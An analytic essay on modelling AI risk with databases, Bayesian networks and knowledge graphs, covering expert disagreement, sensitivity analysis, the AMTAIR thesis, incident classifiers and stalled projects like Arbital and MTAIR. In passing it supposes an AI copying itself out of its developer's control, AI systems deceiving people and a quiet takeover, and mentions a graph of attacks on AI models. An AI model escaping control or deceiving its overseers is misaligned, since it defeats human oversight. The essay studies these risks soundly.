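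Experts often give very different numbers for the same node. Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 35% in the three-premise version of his argument, and Soares put it at 95%. Larger groups also differ. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where participants had months to read one another's arguments, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

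A graph usually holds one number per cell, so the modeller has to combine the experts' answers. If one expert says 2% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 26%. Another respectable method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which combines 1 to 49 and 1 to 1 into 1 to 7, or 12.5%. Someone who sees only "0.26" or "0.125" will not learn that the experts differed by a factor of 25. Running the graph once for each expert preserves the disagreement.

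Numbers from a panel can also be hard to combine. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if everyone carries on as now. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the 18 were independent, but it could be as low as 10% if they all described the same underlying disaster. The panel rated the risks one by one, so readers can't tell from its answers which figure is closer to its view, and they need a model of how the risks overlap to estimate the total.

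### Which numbers matter?

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a result depends on each uncertain estimate. The modeller changes one input at a time across a plausible range and sees how far the answer moves. In the invented example of the developer who is sometimes in a hurry, the probability of harm was 0.0208. Here is what happens when three of the inputs vary:

| Input | Original | Range | Probability of harm |
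|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is in a hurry | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.0131 to 0.0285 |
| Oversight fails under haste | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 | 0.0138 to 0.0278 |
| Oversight fails without haste | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.0202 to 0.0214 |

The answer would barely change if the third estimate were off by half. If the developer has money for one more study, the developer should use it to find out how often its staff are rushed.

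The same method can test a decision. In the original example, removing haste worked better than halving the failures of oversight. With the other numbers fixed, that remains true as long as the developer is in a hurry more than about 2% of the time. So a manager who doesn't know whether the right figure is 10% or 40% can still choose between the two measures if they cost about the same. The best answer to people who dismiss a model because its inputs are guesses is that some of those guesses don't need to be accurate.

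But the test works only within the graph the modeller has drawn. Suppose the modeller left out haste, gave each safeguard a failure probability of 0.10, and varied one of those probabilities from 0.05 to 0.15. The result would run from 0.005 to 0.015, which excludes the correct value of 0.0208 even though the range looks like a fair statement of the uncertainty.

A wrong gate can distort the result even more. In the example of a seed AI with four safety measures, the choice of gate moved the probability of failure from 6% to 94%. Changing the inputs alone would bring the 94% down to 6% only if each measure's chance of failing fell from 50% to about 1.6%. Few experts would be wrong by that much, but Barrett and Baum themselves couldn't decide on the gate. Modellers should therefore also run rival graphs, and report when the choice of graph affects the result more than the numbers in it.

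### Links that time can test

Consulting more experts or doing more sensitivity runs won't show whether an estimate was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are an attempt to get at least part of the answer within a few years. Interviewers ask an expert which near-term events would most change their mind about a distant outcome, then turn each event into a question with a deadline and clear rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters estimate the probability of the event, and the probability of the distant outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't.

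In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a regulator will confirm by 2030 that an AI system has copied itself out of its developer's control. She thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate must be 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 3.6%. The question is worth asking because the answer would move her estimate substantially, to either 10% or 2%. If her two conditional estimates were 3.7% and 3.6%, the answer would barely change it.

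In 2030 someone can score her first forecast, which gave the event a probability of 0.2. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. She would get 0.04 (0.2²) if no regulator confirmed such an event and 0.64 (0.8²) if one did. One score proves little, since unlikely things happen, but scores on several dozen questions make clear whose probabilities deserve attention.

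In its report on the method, *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute found that questions from these interviews were far more informative about extinction risk than popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The comparison is based on estimates from eight superforecasters, so it shows that answers to the questions would change those forecasters' minds, but not yet that the changes would make their forecasts more accurate.

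The links are harder to score than the events. Nobody can check the 10% until 2100. A shorter link, such as "if A happens by 2028, will B happen by 2030?", can be tested sooner, but only if A happens. A question can also be useful without being about a cause. The regulator's announcement would be evidence of danger, but banning such announcements would make nobody safer, so a modeller can't simply turn the branches of a conditional tree into the arrows of a causal graph.

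### Are words any safer than numbers?

Modellers reply to critics of their numbers that prose contains the same guesses, written as "likely" or "a real risk". The classic evidence is in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) by Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for estimates. In 1951 his staff wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a policymaker asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The policymaker was startled, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

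Defining probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from its reports, many chose figures well below that, even when they had the definitions in front of them. More readers chose a figure in the intended range when the sentence gave the numbers next to the words.

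Replacing Carlsmith's 35% with "quite possibly" would make it harder to compare with Soares's estimate or to score later, without making it better founded. But the critics do have a point. An author who knows only that tests "could not rule out" a danger can say so in a sentence, but will be tempted to make up a number when there is an empty probability cell to fill. Allowing a range or a blank cell removes much of that temptation. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, have the analyst abstain if plausible values for a harm span more than a factor of 100.

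These defects don't come from the structured format, since they would remain if the entry were rewritten as a paragraph. An essayist who relied on the same newspapers would share their bias and read more about chatbots than about credit scores. The experts would still disagree, and a writer on the Uber case would still have to decide how much to blame the software and how much to blame the reviewer. Structured formats make these defects easier to notice, because someone can compare two coders' labels or ask what a total leaves out.

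Using prose instead would avoid other defects. A paragraph can mention fraud and false information without choosing between them. It doesn't give a careful study and a passing remark one row each, which readers might then count equally, and it doesn't compound a mistaken assumption over ten further steps of calculation. These are real drawbacks of categories and calculations, though designers can reduce most of them. For example, one taxonomy in the AI Incident Database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keeps the annotator's reasons and the relevant snippets of the reports. According to Paeth and colleagues, editors can then upgrade or downgrade a label as more evidence arrives. A chart that adds the "known" and "potential" causes together loses this distinction.

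## Do language models make structure cheap or unnecessary?

Keeping the reasons and snippets behind every label takes people a long time. If language models can read documents, fill in the fields and draw the arrows, databases and graphs become quick to build. But models that read that well can also answer a question straight from the text, so perhaps nobody needs the database.

### Turning an argument into a network

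Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis, describes a program called AMTAIR that turns written arguments into Bayesian networks. It is meant to automate the modelling that the team behind *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* did by hand. Meyer first tries it on a toy text about a lawn, according to which rain wets the grass, the sprinkler also wets the grass, and people usually leave the sprinkler off when it rains. The program works roughly like this:

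1. It strips out the formatting and picks the passages that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the variables and what affects what. Here there are three variables (rain, sprinkler, wet grass) and three arrows, including one from rain to the sprinkler.
3. The program writes a question for every probability the network needs, such as how likely the sprinkler is to run when it rains.
4. The language model answers from the text where it can and estimates where it can't.
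5. The program builds the network and draws it on a web page, where a reader can click on a node to see its probabilities.

A person can check the arrows first because they come before the numbers. Meyer writes in the thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, that some researchers found the arrows useful without probabilities.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. The model turned "usually" leaving the sprinkler off when it rains into a 1% chance that it runs, but "usually" could also describe someone who runs it on one rainy day in ten. If a value is missing, the program fills it in with as few assumptions as possible, which for a node with two states means 50%. That is harmless for a sprinkler, but 50% would be a startling default for the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity.

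Meyer's main test was Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. AMTAIR produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows in minutes, where Meyer thinks an expert might have needed days. Carlsmith's report is a favourable case because, as Meyer points out in another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, its premises and probabilities are already explicit. Even so, the network raised more than 100 probability questions, and Carlsmith's argument has six premises. Some of the questions are just complements of others (the chance of deployment and the chance of no deployment), but the model still had to supply many values itself. It gave these probabilities that developers deploy a possibly misaligned system:

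| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

They are plausible, but none of them is among Carlsmith's six estimates. A reader who finds them in a network labelled with Carlsmith's name will probably take them for his. In an example of a policy analysis, Meyer puts the chance of deploying a misaligned system at 0.7 in "Carlsmith's original model", supposes that compulsory safety certification cuts this to between 0.1 and 0.2, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%.

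### Checking the sums

The 5% agrees with Carlsmith's published result but not with the rest of the network. In the excerpt that Meyer prints, human disempowerment has a probability of 0.208. If it happens, the probability of existential catastrophe is 0.95, and if it doesn't, the probability is zero. The network therefore implies

0.208 × 0.95 + 0.792 × 0 ≈ 0.198

or about 20%, four times the figure attached to the catastrophe node.

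There is a similar mistake in the lawn example. It rains with probability 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the overall probability that the sprinkler runs is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322

Meyer's table gives the probability of wet grass as 0.322 and that of the sprinkler as 0.448. However, 0.322 is the sprinkler's probability, and the figure for wet grass should be about 0.453. Calculations from the conditional probabilities would still be correct, but the program labels the nodes in its diagram with the stored figures, so readers would see the wrong ones.

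Meyer reports that the probabilities in the lawn example are coherent because each set adds up to 1. The sets do add up to 1, as do those printed for the two Carlsmith nodes, but evidently nobody compared a node's probabilities with those for its causes.

The thesis also compares AMTAIR with human readers. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who have experience in formal logic, separately drew networks from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about near-term AI and existential risk. They needed four to six hours each, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. The two people agreed almost perfectly on the main nodes and arrows, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The thesis reports that AMTAIR found the same main causal chain as the human readers and that its probabilities fell within the range of theirs, though the second result isn't a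 hard test where that range is 30 points wide.

The thesis gives no score for any of this. Meyer planned a sensible validation, with five to ten experts and separate measures for arrows and probabilities, but nobody had carried it out. The design chapter leaves full validation to future work and describes what it "would likely reveal", yet the conclusion lists the validation framework among the project's achievements.

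In *Discussion*, Meyer gives an example of where the program is likely to fail. He imagines a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives work against safety. The program might record two separate claims and lose the connection between them, which is the point of the sentence. It is also poor at distinguishing a claim that supports another from one that is merely related to it. Often the author hadn't made this clear, so a failed extraction can show a writer which sentence to fix.

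A language model can draft a causal graph in minutes, but someone still has to check it. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to find and judge the passage behind each arrow, checking Carlsmith's 29 arrows will take almost five hours, not counting the probabilities. This still saves time if the alternative is days of modelling.

### What experts found in 600 triples

The evidence about extraction is better for a narrower subject, attacks on AI models and defences against them. *A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) describes a knowledge graph built from 780 research papers on this subject. The software extracts only the kinds of entity and relation that its ontology allows, and it accepts a triple only with a supporting quotation from the same paper. If one paper reports that a defence mitigates an attack and another reports that the attack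 bypasses the defence, the graph keeps both claims with their quotations.

Experts judged 600 candidate triples, and the extractor scored 0.92 for precision and 0.84 for F1. Precision is the share of the triples it accepted that were correct. Recall is the share of the correct triples that it accepted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two published figures imply a recall of about 0.77. If the set contained 100 correct triples, the extractor would find about 77 of them, miss 23, and add seven wrong ones. The graph is therefore better for finding evidence for a particular claim than for concluding that no defence exists, since the extractor may have missed one.

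The measured recall may also be too high. The experts judged a pool of candidates, so the extractor would not have been penalised for missing a link that every method contributing to the pool had also missed. They counted a triple as correct if the paper supported it, without testing whether the defence works.

Older extraction tools scored 0.19 to 0.36 lower than the new system, but a simpler method, which prompts a language model to fill in a structured template, reached an F1 of 0.83. On this test, then, the ontology and the required quotations added little to careful prompting. The quotations are still useful because a reader can use them to check any single triple without repeating the experts' work.

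In the graph, 73% of attacks have at least one defence that a paper supports and no other claim contradicts. Joining the same kinds of node at random still gave a share of between 56% and 60%. Most of the apparent coverage therefore comes from having many links in the graph, and the figure is weak evidence of how well protected AI systems are.

### Sorting 1,600 incidents by machine

Classification is easier than extraction because the program only has to choose from a list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Incident Tracker uses a language-model pipeline, built by Arcola AI, to process reports of 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The pipeline assigns categories from the MIT repository's taxonomies and rates the severity of the harm on a scale based on CSET's. If the MIT team changes a category, a program can reclassify all 1,600 incidents, which would be tedious to do by hand.

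The team has used spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool, but it has not completed a systematic validation and asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative. Spot-checks don't show how common the mistakes are unless someone picks the incidents at random and records how many were misclassified.

The overall error rate wouldn't be enough either, because even a low rate can badly distort the count for a rare category. Suppose 16 of the 1,600 incidents involve harmful interactions between AI systems. If a classifier finds all 16 but also wrongly adds 2% of the other 1,584, or about 32, the chart will show 48 such incidents. That is three times the true number, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

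A useful validation would take fairly little work. People could label a random sample of 150 incidents, as many as Jiao and colleagues used, and compare their labels with the machine's. If 90% matched, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 85% and 95%. They would need extra examples from the rare categories. Two people should label each incident, because how often they agree shows how well a machine could be expected to do.

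### A wiki written by language models

Longterm Wiki, which contains the record of Carlsmith's argument described earlier, takes automation furthest. Language models write all of it, including the essays, estimates and diagrams, under one author's direction. He estimates that a basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30. Drafting this kind of structure has therefore become cheap, since a wiki of 150 basic pages would cost less than $1,000.

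According to Longterm Wiki's *Schema Diagrams*, the wiki had 24 types of entity in early 2026, including risks, policies, people, arguments and "cruxes" (points on which a disagreement turns). It had 45 types of relation in five groups:

| Group | Some of the relations |
|---|---|
| Causal | causes, drives, leads-to, contributes-to |
| Mitigation | mitigates, blocks, addresses |
| Dependency | requires, enables, child-of |
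| Measurement | measures, increases, decreases, supports |
| Classification | example, scenario, consequence |

This is more than most people would bother to define by hand, and it has brought back the problem that shared vocabularies were supposed to solve. One page may link competition to a risk with "drives", another with "causes" and a third with "leads to". A search for one relation will miss the other two unless somebody has set the software to treat them alike. "Increases" and "decreases" sound causal but are grouped under measurement, and "consequence", which AIRO uses for a causal link, is under classification. Ordinary relations and causal arrows can both be weak or strong, but the strength in between is called "moderate" for relations and "medium" for arrows.

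The wiki has three kinds of graph. Individual pages have small cause-and-effect diagrams, whose arrows have a strength and a direction (increases, decreases or mixed). Separate graphs show how risks depend on one another. A single master graph holds a causal model of the whole subject, and pages can display just the part that concerns them. Displaying only part of the graph is a good idea, because Kleinberg and Marsh's participants did much better when they saw only the relevant part of a diagram. But the same arrow can appear in several graphs, and the design doesn't guarantee that an editor who weakens it in one will weaken it in the others.

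EA Crux Project's *Entity Relationship Graph*, an early version of the wiki's network, shows what can happen when pages multiply faster than links. It had 150 nodes and 295 links, but 38 nodes had no links. These included "misaligned-catastrophe", the cases for and against existential risk from AI, and the pages on why alignment might be hard or easy. A reader who followed links from a risk could therefore never reach the catastrophe or the arguments about whether to expect one. The AI company Anthropic had the most links, 32, presumably because the pages mention it often and not because of its place in any causal chain.

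### Where the wiki's numbers come from

The wiki's author warns that any percentage or grade without a citation may well be a guess by the model. This warning is worth taking literally, because the schema makes it easy to store a number and doesn't require a source.

The sample file in the documentation has two facts about Anthropic. Its founding year is 2021, and the source is "Wikipedia", which anyone can look up. The company's valuation has no source. The file calculates it by multiplying the company's funding by 1.5, and gives no reason for the 1.5. If Anthropic had raised $20 billion, the wiki would show a valuation of $30 billion, whatever investors had actually agreed to pay. (The file is only an illustration of the format, but an odd one to choose.)

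The third number is the ">10% by 2070" in the record of Carlsmith's argument. This figure is genuine, but the record lists no sources, so a reader has to check Carlsmith's report to confirm it.

The first of the three numbers has a citation, the second has a formula, and the third has no support. The formula is better than nothing because a reader can see the 1.5 and object to it. If a model had written only "$30 billion" in a paragraph, the reader would have no multiplier to question. The schema also has a field for confidence (low, medium or high), but if the model that guessed the number also fills in that field, the confidence rating is a guess too.

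### Asking the documents directly

The wiki's author suggests that readers ask their own language model to search the wiki and summarise the relevant parts. Supporters of the second claim would skip the wiki and give the model the original documents.

The usual method is retrieval, in which software splits the documents into passages, finds those whose meaning seems closest to the question, and gives them to a language model to write an answer. Graph-based retrieval looks for nodes instead and can follow the links between them. This should help when the answer is spread over several documents, none of which closely resembles the question.

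In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) tested graphs on questions about the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and OWASP's list of security risks for language models. They wrote 42 questions, from simple definitions to comparisons across all three documents. Five language models each built two graphs. One used a fixed schema, with seven types of entity and six relations from AIRO. The other was an "open" graph, for which the model made up its own types. For simple questions, the software fetched the closest nodes and some of their neighbours. For hard ones, the language model explored the graph as an agent, in up to seven steps.

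A separate judge, also a language model, compared each answer with a reference answer and the policy text, and scored it from 1 to 5:

| Model | No documents or graph | AIRO graph | Open graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| nemotron:30b | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| granite4:micro | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

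Every model did better with a graph. But whenever the software found a node, it also gave the model the original passage that the node came from. These are the combinations that Baldwin and Ghanavati could have compared:

| | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without policy text | Tested | Not tested |
| With policy text | Not tested | Tested |

The experiment compared models given neither the policy text nor the graph with models given both, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the graph. Some of it surely came from the text, because the most consistent improvements were on questions that ask for a definition or a detail, where quoting the policy helps. When gpt-5-mini was asked without any documents what a high-risk AI system is, it referred vaguely to two annexes. With the AIRO graph, it quoted the right article and listed all twelve of a provider's obligations. Ordinary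 retrieval, without a graph, might have found the same articles.

Gains for lists were small or mixed, which is more awkward for supporters of graphs because a database should be best at listing the members of a category. The extracting models had often put several of the Act's high-risk categories into one node's description instead of giving each its own node, and a graph doesn't help with a list stored as prose.

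Differences in wording also caused problems. One question was which requirements in the three documents relate to unbiased training data. The answer from gpt-5-mini's AIRO graph left out OWASP's entry on data poisoning, because the words "poisoning" and "bias" have little in common. Smaller models struggled to explore a graph at all. On the hard questions, gpt-5-mini collected an average of 5.9 pieces of evidence, while two of the smaller models collected 0.5 and so were mostly answering from memory.

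The fixed schema gave no clear advantage. The open graph scored higher with three models and the AIRO graph with two, mostly by small margins. This counts against the idea that a model needs a formal ontology to answer questions, but the experiment didn't measure an ontology's main purpose, which is to let separate databases work together. The open schemas also had a drawback, since one model created 47 types of entity and used many of them only once.

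All five models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger model might need less help from a graph, or might build a better one. The experiment also used graphs from only one attempt by each model, though a second run on the same text can produce a different graph.

Other comparisons do include text. Baldwin and Ghanavati cite work by Chung and colleagues (2025) in which a system with a graph outperformed text-only systems at checking compliance. Another test compared the AI-security graph with text-only methods at recommending a defence for an attack. The graph ranked the correct defence first for 39% of the attacks, compared with about 19% for the best text-only method. That is a large improvement, though the first recommendation was still wrong for most attacks. The task also favours the graph, since its builders set out to collect links between attacks and defences.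 The result doesn't show that a graph would help someone who wants Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that AI systems will deceive people, because those are in one passage that a model can read.

### Which jobs still need stored structure?

The second claim is mostly right when the task is to look something up or explain it. If the official with the Uber case wants to know why Manjang lost his account, a model can explain it from the tribunal's decision and the news reports, including who disputes what. A model should also be able to match an entry about "skin-tone bias" with one about "inaccuracy for darker skin", even if no editor has linked them.

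Counting is different because the model has to classify every incident. Suppose she asks how many incidents involved a failed face check, and that 60 of the 1,600 did. If the software retrieves only the 20 closest reports, the model can't count more than 20 incidents. To get the right total, it would have to go through all 1,600 and label each one. If it saves those labels, it has added a field to the database. If it discards them, nobody can check the borderline cases, and the next person to ask may get a different total without being able to find out why. Saved labels also let people correct a count. In the rare-category example, someone who checked the 48 flagged incidents would find that only 16 belonged there.

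Consistency checks need numbers in known places. The mistake in AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument is easy to prove because the network gives one probability for disempowerment and another for catastrophe if disempowerment happens. A program could multiply the two for every network it builds and stop when the result doesn't match. A model reading an essay might notice the contradiction, but it might also gloss over it. Structure also helps with comparing interventions, because someone can change one probability in a stored network, rerun it and know that the other assumptions are unchanged. A model that answers afresh may change those too.

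Tracking where a claim came from doesn't require a graph. It is enough to store the claim with its source passage and the name of the person or program that linked them. Software can then confirm that the passage is in the source, and a person can judge whether it supports the claim. A model answering from text can also give quotations, and often that is all a reader needs. Stored links are more useful when many people rely on the same claim, because a link has to be checked only once, while each new answer from a model has to be checked again.

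Language models therefore make it less necessary to decide in advance what to store. When the official has a question the database wasn't designed to answer, she can have a model label every incident, use the total in a memo, and delete the labels. If she wants to publish the total in a case against Uber, she should keep the labels, because the company's lawyers will ask which incidents she counted.

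## Are the databases and graphs kept up and used?

Stored labels and links are worth creating only if someone keeps them up to date and other people use them. Sceptics doubt that this happens often enough to justify the work. When the man running a project to map AI policy announced that he was stopping, a commenter congratulated him, replying that knowledge representation and similar tools "have consumed many years of brilliant lives - usually with marginal results".

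### Three projects that stalled

*Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes a proposed graph, shared among researchers, of policy proposals, arguments, open questions and facts about the world. The author had worked on the project for a month or two when the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, turned down his request for money.

He objects to ordinary articles, or "linear text", mostly because they waste effort. Authors leave out much of what they learn, and some never publish. The replies to an argument may be spread across a dozen papers. People debate in whole articles, answering six paragraphs of criticism with seven of their own, so it is hard to see which points remain unanswered. He adds that rocket engineers don't analyse a complex system in sentences alone.

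He imagines a researcher studying whether the US should require AI systems to be interpretable, who finds that the answer depends partly on competition with China. At present, she has to read up on several fields. If others had already graphed the main findings and open questions, he thinks she could plausibly save more than half the time a literature review takes.

He suggested that about 20 interns and junior researchers could do the upkeep. To use invented hours, if each spent ten hours a week on it, upkeep would take 200 hours a week. If the graph saved ten hours on a 20-hour literature review, it would need about 20 such readers every week to break even, or fewer if they were senior researchers whose time is worth more than an intern's. With only three readers a week, even a good graph would take more time than it saved.

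He also chose to leave probabilities until later because he worried that projects such as MTAIR would struggle to attract the critical mass of contributors a shared graph needs while concentrating on estimates and calculations. The worry is plausible, but he stopped before anyone could test his approach. The refused grant is also weak evidence against the idea, since he doesn't give the fund's reasons.

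Arbital is better evidence because it ran for about three years and had some users. (The explanation of the multiple-stage fallacy comes from Arbital.) Alexei Andreev and Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2015 as a website where each page would explain one concept. Pages linked to the concepts they required and taught, so that the software could choose a sequence of pages for each reader. Arbital had too few writers even at first, when nobody was asked for probabilities.

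Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, blames the site's failure on the difficulty of finding users, poor choices about which features to build first, and his and Yudkowsky's different ideas of how to run the project. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day. The developers spent a long time perfecting the links between about 30 pages. People said they would love to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody would write any. The team then switched to debates, in which readers could attach probabilities to claims and authors could reuse those claims elsewhere. Most people weren't willing to do the extra work this required. Two of the team left in 2017, and by the end of the year Andreev had given up on a third version.

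Yudkowsky had expected to bring in users once Arbital was ready, but Andreev concedes that it never became ready enough to test this. The team also never finished the ratings and reputation points that might have rewarded writers. The full design might still have worked, but Arbital's failure shows how risky it is to build a tool that needs so many features before it can attract contributors.

The forum LessWrong took over Arbital's pages in 2025. The pages are still useful as essays. For example, a reader can follow the explanation of the multiple-stage fallacy without software that chooses the next page.

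MTAIR's later history is harder to establish. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced the project with a preliminary version of the model, and the team got further than its 2022 summary report. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a working model of Carlsmith's argument. Visitors can open it in a browser, set the probability of each premise with a slider and see the result. They can also use estimates from the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report in August 2022, whose median for an existential catastrophe is 9.15%. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the argument.

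This gave users the adjustable probabilities that the team had planned, but only for one argument, not the whole map. Participants at a workshop then found problems that adjusting the probabilities could not fix. Several wanted to split the third premise in two, because the chance that someone builds a misaligned system is separate from the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural intermediate stage for some kinds of takeover, such as a quiet one through manipulation and economic pressure.

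Sammy Martin, who worked on the model, has since described himself as "formerly of the MTAIR project". In mid-2025, Manheim's organisation, ALTER (2025), began a project on technical AI futures and their uncertainties. The subject is close to MTAIR's, but the project isn't necessarily a continuation, and a year later ALTER (2026) described AI policy and standards as its primary focus. MTAIR is probably best described as dormant, since nobody seems to have announced that it was over.

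The work required may be part of the reason. Meyer estimates in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that turning one argument into a formal model took MTAIR 200 to 400 hours of expert work, or five to ten weeks for one person, and that an update meant rebuilding most of the model. Meyer was promoting an automated replacement and had a reason to stress how much work the old method took. Changing a number with the sliders is easy, but splitting a premise changes the structure, and then someone has to rewrite the questions, collect new estimates and check the calculation.

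### The tools that are still running

The MIT repository has grown from 43 documents to 74 since 2024. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* lists a core team of eight, over 360 citations, over 370,000 website users and over 800,000 page views. That is about two page views per user, so many visitors probably glance at a table and leave.

The testimonials on the same page are stronger evidence, although the initiative chose them. The governance company Credo AI used the repository and the list of mitigations as foundations for its framework, which connects more than 100 regulations with over 80 risk scenarios and more than 100 controls. This use was demanding because Credo AI had to fit its product to somebody else's categories.

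For AIRO and VAIR, the vocabularies for describing AI systems and their risks, there is a proper count. Golpayegani and colleagues looked up the works that cited their earlier papers on the two vocabularies, as listed by Google Scholar in July 2026. They left out the first author's own papers, works in other languages and works they couldn't read in full. That left 121 works, 63 citing AIRO and 58 citing VAIR. Ten are in both sets, so there are really 111 different works. A work can appear in more than one row of this table:

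| What the citing work did | AIRO | VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned it as related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reused the ontology | 22 | 8 |
| Cited it for background | 9 | 21 |
| Reused its analysis of the AI Act | 3 | 14 |
| Planned to use it | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluated it | 0 | 2 |
| Adopted its method of development | 1 | 1 |

About a third of the works citing AIRO reused it, which is respectable for an academic ontology. But "reuse" includes reading the vocabulary as a list of concepts, without loading it into any software. Three of the 22 works that reused it come from the same group of researchers at IBM. Another is Baldwin and Ghanavati's experiment, which reused AIRO in order to test it and found that its relations brought no clear advantage.

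More works used VAIR's legal analysis than used VAIR itself. The popular part was the five-part comparison with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which would flag Proctify. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs adopted it in a series of papers. Anyone can make that comparison by hand, and defenders of prose could fairly say that the formal vocabulary's most useful product was a paragraph of legal interpretation.

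Citations can also understate use, because a company can describe its products with AIRO without publishing anything. However, Golpayegani and colleagues haven't applied the vocabularies in a real setting themselves, and they found only two works that had reached AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary, the larger standard that absorbed it. They also counted the works themselves, using a language model to help summarise the papers, so an outsider might sort some of the works differently.

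### What the survivors have in common

The obvious candidates are paid staff, a legal need and a simple format. None of them explains every case.

Arbital raised $300,000, so money alone isn't enough to keep a project going. Its full-time team built software and relied mostly on volunteers to write the pages. MIT's researchers read the documents and enter the rows themselves, and visitors can benefit without contributing anything. The incident databases get much of their raw material from news reports, which journalists would have written anyway for their own readers. The frozen project's plan for 20 junior researchers suggests that its author had seen the problem of finding people to supply the content.

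The AI Act gave AIRO a purpose, and Credo AI's customers presumably want help with regulations. But some of the Act's obligations had yet to take effect in July 2026, so much of AIRO's use so far has been in preparation for them. Demand could grow when companies have to file the documents. The MIT repository has been kept up and used even though no law requires people to consult it.

Simpler formats have a better record of being kept up and used. MIT publishes its taxonomy as a spreadsheet, which Golpayegani and colleagues don't count as machine-readable. Software can't infer much from it, but anybody can open it, and Credo AI evidently found it good enough to build on. MTAIR's team did its own modelling and still stalled, perhaps because each model needed weeks of expert work and interested only people who cared about the argument it represented.

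These are only a few cases, and the projects still running are recent. MIT's team began its search in April 2024, so the repository has not yet lasted as long as Arbital did. Golpayegani and colleagues depend on research grants, which are temporary. Moving AIRO into the Data Privacy Vocabulary gives it some protection, because a standing community group can maintain the terms if the original team moves on.

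### Has a database or graph changed a decision?

Suppose the official with the Uber case opens MIT's page on discrimination. This adds a user to the website, and may add a citation to the repository if she mentions the page in a memo. But the page has an effect only if it leads her to do something different, such as requiring careful human review where she would otherwise have asked for better software. She could check this by writing down her preferred measure before she opens the page and comparing it with what she chooses afterwards.

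Hardly anyone collects evidence on how these databases and graphs are used. Peter Vartarian at MIT is leading what the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the first ecosystem-wide study of how people interact with AI incident databases. It should at least show who uses them and what they look for.

Incident databases may not help engineers. Richards and colleagues explain that aviation has investigators who establish why a plane crashed, while AI incident databases rely on news reports. Several critics argue that these reports contain too little information for a developer to avoid the same mistake. An engineer who reads about Manjang's case learns that Uber's check apparently failed, but not which threshold, camera or training data was responsible. The entry could still help unions or regulators, who mainly need to know that the problem exists and whom it affected.

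The clearest account of a model changing a decision comes from another field. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies were deadlocked for decades over what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. According to the paper, a model redirected the discussion to specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan. The state legislature then made the plan law, almost unanimously, as AB 2503.

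The story comes from advocates of modelling who say they witnessed it first-hand, and nobody can know whether a good mediator with a written report would have done as well. But it does involve a real decision with a bill number. Nobody seems to have published a comparable case for a database or graph of AI risk. MIT lists frameworks, analyses and tools that drew on its data, but none of the examples describes a changed law, deployment or budget.

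The oil platforms may also have been an easier problem, because the parties had a definite set of structures to deal with and a legislature could settle the matter. The same article acknowledges that experts on AI risk disagree about probabilities far more than experts in most other fields. A model can show AI risk experts where they disagree, but it may not lead them to agree on a plan.

### How each form goes out of date

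Reports need upkeep as well. Carlsmith's published premises still give his old estimate, and his later, higher estimate appears only in a note. The *International AI Safety Report* stays current through new editions, each of which takes many experts to produce. Keeping prose current means rereading all of it, because a new finding in one chapter can undermine a sentence in another.

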